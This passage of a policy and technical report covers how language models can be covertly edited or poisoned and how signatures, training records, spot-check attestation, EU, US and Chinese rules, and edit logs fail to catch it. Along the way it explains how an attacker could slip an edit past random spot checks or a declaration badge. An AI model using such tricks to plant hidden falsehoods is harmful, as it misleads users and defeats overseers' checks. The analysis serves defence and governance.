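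When a company fine-tunes a model and signs it, a valid signature shows only that someone with the company's signing identity approved the files. Google (2025) presents signing as a way to verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created, but the company could have edited a fact before signing. A lookalike publisher can also sign under its own name, so a signed PoisonGPT would have passed verification for any user who expected the signer to be "EleuterAI". The original developer's signature doesn't cover the company's version, because fine-tuning changes the files.

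A training record covers the step between the two versions. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), it can list the data, code, software environment, training settings and type of chip, and the hashes of the finished files. The signer binds these claims to one file, so nobody can reuse them for another. For the medical model, the record would list the developer's release as the input and the clinic's file as the output. If someone made a ROME edit before training, the input hash would no longer match the developer's release. If they made it afterwards, the hash of the clinic's file would no longer match the record. A falsehood in the training documents would cause neither mismatch. The record would still identify the data set correctly, so someone would have to read the documents to find the falsehood.

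A company that writes its own record of how a model was trained can leave out a step. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that runs the training itself in a fixed workflow, then hashes and signs the results. Customers can't run their own code on it, because they could use that code to falsify the record.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company trains a model at full speed on ordinary chips and commits to hashes of the model's intermediate states along the way. Its client can later recompute parts of the run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The client learns whether the results match without seeing the weights.

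Spot checks like these would often miss a single edit. If the company slips an edit into one of N segments of the run, and the client recomputes m segments chosen at random, then

$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{m}{N}$$

so checking a tenth of the run catches the edit 10% of the time. Ten random checks would almost certainly expose a company that had falsified half of its run, but an editor needs only one segment.

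*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a company prove, without revealing its data, that it used the declared data and followed the declared rules. The paper acknowledges that such a proof is of little use unless the claims about the data are credible.

| Check | What the clinic learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Its files match a published list | An attacker replaced the files and the list |
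| Signature | Someone with this signing identity approved the files | The signer edited the model first, or has a lookalike name |
| Training record | The recorder vouches that certain data and code turned one file into another | The recorder left out a step, or the data contain falsehoods |

A model can pass all three checks and still give wrong answers. A model whose training ended in 2024 can have a matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate record, but it will still name Scholz as Germany's chancellor. If a volunteer edits it to name Merz, the answer will be correct, but the developer's signature will no longer be valid.

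*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each party who modifies a model needs its own attestation, so the time needed to check them one after another grows in proportion to the number of parties. A model that has passed through five publishers needs five good records, and if one is missing, later records can't fill the gap.

### Signing and lineage records in use

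The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF designed its Model Signing project for models of any format and size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or ordinary key pairs. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer launched the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Maruseac (2025) presented the specification that June and credited contributors from companies including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

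A company can contribute to a signing standard without signing its own models. NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac wants signatures checked when a publisher uploads a model to a hub, when a company deploys it, and when someone uses it to build another model. The last check would have helped the imaginary school that built its chatbot on PoisonGPT, if the school had known whose signature to expect. Maruseac describes signing data sets as a later step.

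Hugging Face displays a "model tree" showing which model each upload descends from. The tree for Perplexity AI's *R1 1776*, for example, lists it as a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1 and shows 11 further fine-tunes and 12 compressed versions descending from R1 1776. This helps an examiner find the right original for comparison. But uploaders supply this information, so an attacker could name a clean model as the parent of an edited one without mentioning the edit. Youssef and colleagues complained in 2025 that model-sharing sites don't verify whether an upload results from the training its publisher describes.

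CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, have the same weakness. They can record a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it, as Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. He also finds no service in production that signs each answer to show which model version produced it. Users of a hosted chatbot never receive the files, so they can't check any of the records in the table.

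### The EU's rules on tampering and modified systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under both sets of rules, most duties fall on the "provider", roughly the person or organisation that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.

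In the April 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover attacks on training data and "model poisoning", which means manipulating a system's pre-trained components.

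This article helps less than Youssef and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a rare law that recognises malicious alteration. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and it binds the system's provider rather than the person who edits a model. Someone who edits an open-weight model usually has permission under its licence and doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability. A company that builds a loan-assessment system on somebody else's edited model would have to take suitable precautions, but current detectors could not guarantee that it would find the edit.

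Article 25 determines who becomes responsible after a change. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a "substantial modification" and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

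The first provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system but must help the new provider. Under amendments made in 2026, this help consists of technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A first provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to provide this help.

Suppose a bank buys a loan-assessment system and edits one fact in its model. The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Updating the name of a finance minister is unlikely to qualify. An edit that changes how the system interprets a type of income might, because it could make decisions less accurate. The size of the change to the weights doesn't indicate whether an edit qualifies. In June 2026, *Evolving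 AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A bank's supplier could therefore find it hard to justify using a model uploaded anonymously. This requirement is probably the most useful protection against edited models in either article.

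The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An amending law postponed the rules from the original date of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

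### How far an edit falls below the compute threshold

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

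A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others.

For Llama 3 8B, the usual estimate of training computation multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens:

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

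A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to training the model on another 5 trillion tokens. In one of the timings given earlier, ten MEMIT edits to the same model took 183 seconds, or about 18 seconds per fact. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual training precision, so one edit needs no more than about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly one 13-millionth of the threshold.

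The table compares this with larger changes. It assumes 1,000 tokens per document for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) and 10,000 tokens per prompt for R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained on about 40,000 prompts. For R1 1776, it also uses the 37 billion parameters active for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's original training.

| Change | Operations | A third of original training | How far below |
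|---|---|---|---|
| One MEMIT edit to Llama 3 8B | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 13 million times |
| The same edit with 40 hours of preparation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| One false fact in Llama 3.3 70B by SDF | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 62,000 times |
| R1 1776 | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 12,000 times |

These estimates are rough, but even a hundredfold error wouldn't change the result. Some commonly edited models may not count as general-purpose models. EleutherAI trained GPT-J, the model that was edited to make PoisonGPT, with about 1.5 × 10²² operations, well below the Commission's guideline of 10²³.

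Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to cover a MEMIT edit would also cover practically every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model. Compute is a poor measure of how much harm a false answer can do. The Commission chose it because a modifier who uses that much has probably changed the model's abilities and used a lot of new data, and it accepts that few modifications currently qualify. A typical edit wouldn't meet the underlying criterion either, since a model that is wrong about one drug is no more general or capable than before.

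A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. Publishers of free, open-source models must still provide the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, control over the weights helps determine whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier.

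The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither the AI Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies. The original developer may not know about the modification, and the modifier isn't a provider, so possibly nobody has to update the documentation. Someone who edits Llama and uploads it thus seems to have no duty under these rules to mention the edit. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so other laws, such as those on fraud and defamation, could still apply to someone who deliberately implants a falsehood.

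### The United States and China

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The total includes later fine-tuning by the same developer, but someone who edits another company's model falls far below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to the public to publish a summary of their training data. Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and fine-tuning qualifies if it materially changes how the system works or performs. Editing one fact probably isn't a material change, and even if it were, a general summary of the data would be unlikely to reveal the edited fact. The California AI Transparency Act, which Youssef and colleagues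 mention, deals mainly with identifying AI-generated images, video and audio.

Three proposals to regulate frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) were before Congress in December 2026. None had become law, so they placed no duties on anyone who modifies a model.

China's *Interim Measures* of 2023 apply to organisations and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public, including services built on somebody else's model. They therefore cover someone who modifies a model and runs it as a public chatbot, but generally not a researcher who edits one privately. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, and when they discover illegal content they must stop generating it and retrain or otherwise adjust the model. The measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese provider may have a legal duty to change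 an accurate answer.

### Verified updates, keys and declarations

Youssef and colleagues propose that sites verify whether a published model results only from the training its publisher claims. Checking a declared edit would take fairly little computation. The publisher could name the original file, the fact triple, the editing method and the settings, and the site could repeat the edit and compare the weights. The comparison would have to allow for tiny discrepancies, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

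Fine-tuning is much harder to verify by repeating it, because that takes as much computation as the original run and requires the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. A managed platform like *AIBoMGen* avoids the need to repeat the run, but it can't yet run custom scripts or unfamiliar training software, so a researcher with a new editing method couldn't use it. Sites that host models could label the verified ones and continue to host the others with little harm to open research, but accepting only verified models would exclude many of the experiments that produced the evidence on editing.

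The second proposal is a model that only the holder of a private key can edit without damaging its general abilities. Youssef and colleagues concede that this would be difficult to build. The lock would have to resist fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, and an attacker with the weights could keep trying different methods in private. The mask that Holmov and colleagues suggested as a lock let 38% of ROME edits succeed. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't recall the copies already in circulation.

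Locking models against editing would mostly burden honest users. A charity that found a dangerous medical error in a locked model would need the developer's permission to correct it. Researchers without the key couldn't edit facts to study how the model stores them. The developer might also lose the EU's open-source exemptions, which require a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely and weights published in a form that can be modified. Above all, whoever held the key would control the model's answers on disputed facts.

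The third proposal is a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would disclose their editing methods and the facts they changed, and sites would reward them with a badge and a more prominent place in curated collections. This would take a maintainer a few minutes, since anyone correcting facts should keep a list anyway. But an attacker could declare ten true corrections, leave out one falsehood and gain trust from the badge.

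Sites could make this kind of cheating riskier by comparing the declaration with the weights. Sun and colleagues found that the rank of the difference between the original and edited matrices generally equals the number of facts in a batch of edits. If a publisher declares ten facts and the difference has rank 11, there may be an undeclared edit. The check works only if the site has the right original and the edited model hasn't been fine-tuned further. An attacker could also hide the extra edit by declaring a harmless eleventh fact that wasn't really edited, so a reviewer would have to test whether each declared fact had changed. A declaration still gives reviewers something definite to test, which makes the badge the most practical of these proposals.

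When an edit removes private information, declaring the edit can help people recover that information. If a badge lists "this person's phone number" as an edited fact, readers learn what to look for, and the number may still be recoverable from the weights. Publishers would need to be able to describe such edits in general terms.

### Retraining R1 on censored topics

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that avoided many political topics. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as harmful. Copies run on private computers showed the same behaviour, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't be the only cause. Outright refusals made up 2.7% of the censored answers. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard statement favourable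 to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

The American company Perplexity responded with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The retraining covered about 300 topics, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. This was ordinary post-training on a large set of examples rather than a knowledge edit, but it raises the same question of who may replace another developer's answers. Perplexity didn't disclose where its replacement answers came from.

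Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on its model page. The evaluation described there used more than 1,000 examples to measure how often a model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer, so a model could score perfectly and still get its facts wrong.

Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 for both censorship and factual accuracy. The model censored none of its answers to their 10,030 prompts, but two AI judges rated only 41.8% and 37.5% of the answers as factually accurate. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because almost 90% of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter posts, many of which may not have a single correct answer, and AI judges make mistakes. Still, the results undermine the idea that a model becomes accurate once it stops refusing.

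The change was also less stable than Perplexity's tests suggested. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. At full precision, it answered the politically sensitive questions, but a version compressed to eight bits per weight still refused some questions in line with Chinese censorship. Compression produces a different file with a different hash, so a test result or signature for the full model doesn't carry over. Each of the 12 compressed versions in R1 1776's model tree would need its own test.

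*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1 has no neutral core underneath its censorship, and that retraining replaces one set of choices about how to answer with another. That seems right, but one set can still be better than the other. The Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 is well documented, so a model that describes it is more accurate than one that changes the subject. Who should govern Taiwan is a political dispute, and an answer that adopted Washington's position would be no more neutral than one that adopted Beijing's. A reasonably retrained model would report the documented events and explain the dispute. If the publisher released its training answers, readers could judge whether they do this.

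R1's open weights at least made the disagreement visible. Naseh and colleagues could study both DeepSeek's version and Perplexity's, and anyone unhappy with Perplexity's answers can retrain R1 again. If R1 had been key-locked, DeepSeek would have kept control of the answers.

### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 shows that an insider may need little technical work to change a model's output. The added instruction took effect at once and required no editing method, training data or knowledge of where a model stores facts.

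Checks on model files would not have caught the change to Grok, because it was made in the text that xAI placed in front of each conversation. The weights could have kept the same hash and a valid signature throughout. Users noticed because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to give one false answer only when somebody asked about that subject could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

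xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts was a sensible response, although publication works only if the published prompt is the one in use. Sigstore's public log suggests a stronger arrangement. A company could require a second person to approve each change and record the hash of every new prompt in a log that employees can't rewrite. An outside auditor with access to the running system could then check that the current prompt matched the latest entry. Ordinary users would still have to trust the auditor, since no hosted service signs its answers in a way that would let them check for themselves.

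### Public logs of factual changes

Developers could also publish a log of the facts they deliberately change. An entry might give the old and new answers, along with the source and the date from which the new answer holds, both of which a fact triple lacks. For the German chancellor, it would name Merz in place of Scholz from 6 May 2025 and cite the Bundestag vote.

With a public log of edits, outsiders could challenge a bad correction and suggest a better source. Maintainers of other models could reuse good corrections, and a company that had fine-tuned an edited model could use the log to retest each edited fact. A log would also make unexplained changes more suspicious. If a chatbot suddenly gave a new answer about a politician and the log had no entry for it, journalists could ask the company why the answer had changed.

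The main practical objection to logging changes in a model's answers is that most of these changes aren't deliberate. Training a new version can alter a very large number of answers at once, and nobody lists them. A log would therefore have to cover only specific interventions, such as weight edits, system prompt instructions and manual corrections in a retrieval store. A developer could avoid logging a change by making it through training data, which is slower but leaves no single step to record.

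A public log could also attract pressure on the developer. Governments, companies and celebrities already have reasons to want certain answers changed, and they would learn from the log that the developer makes such changes on request. But they can already apply this pressure in private, and it would be harder to hide if the log named whoever asked for each change.

Some log entries can't be public because they would repeat private details that an edit removed, or reveal which errors a developer planted to obstruct someone seeking help with a weapon. For these, the developer could publish a hash of each entry and show the full text to an auditor, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the entry later. The developer would need to add a long random string to each entry before hashing it and keep that string secret. Otherwise, anyone could recover a removed phone number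 by hashing every possible number until one matched.
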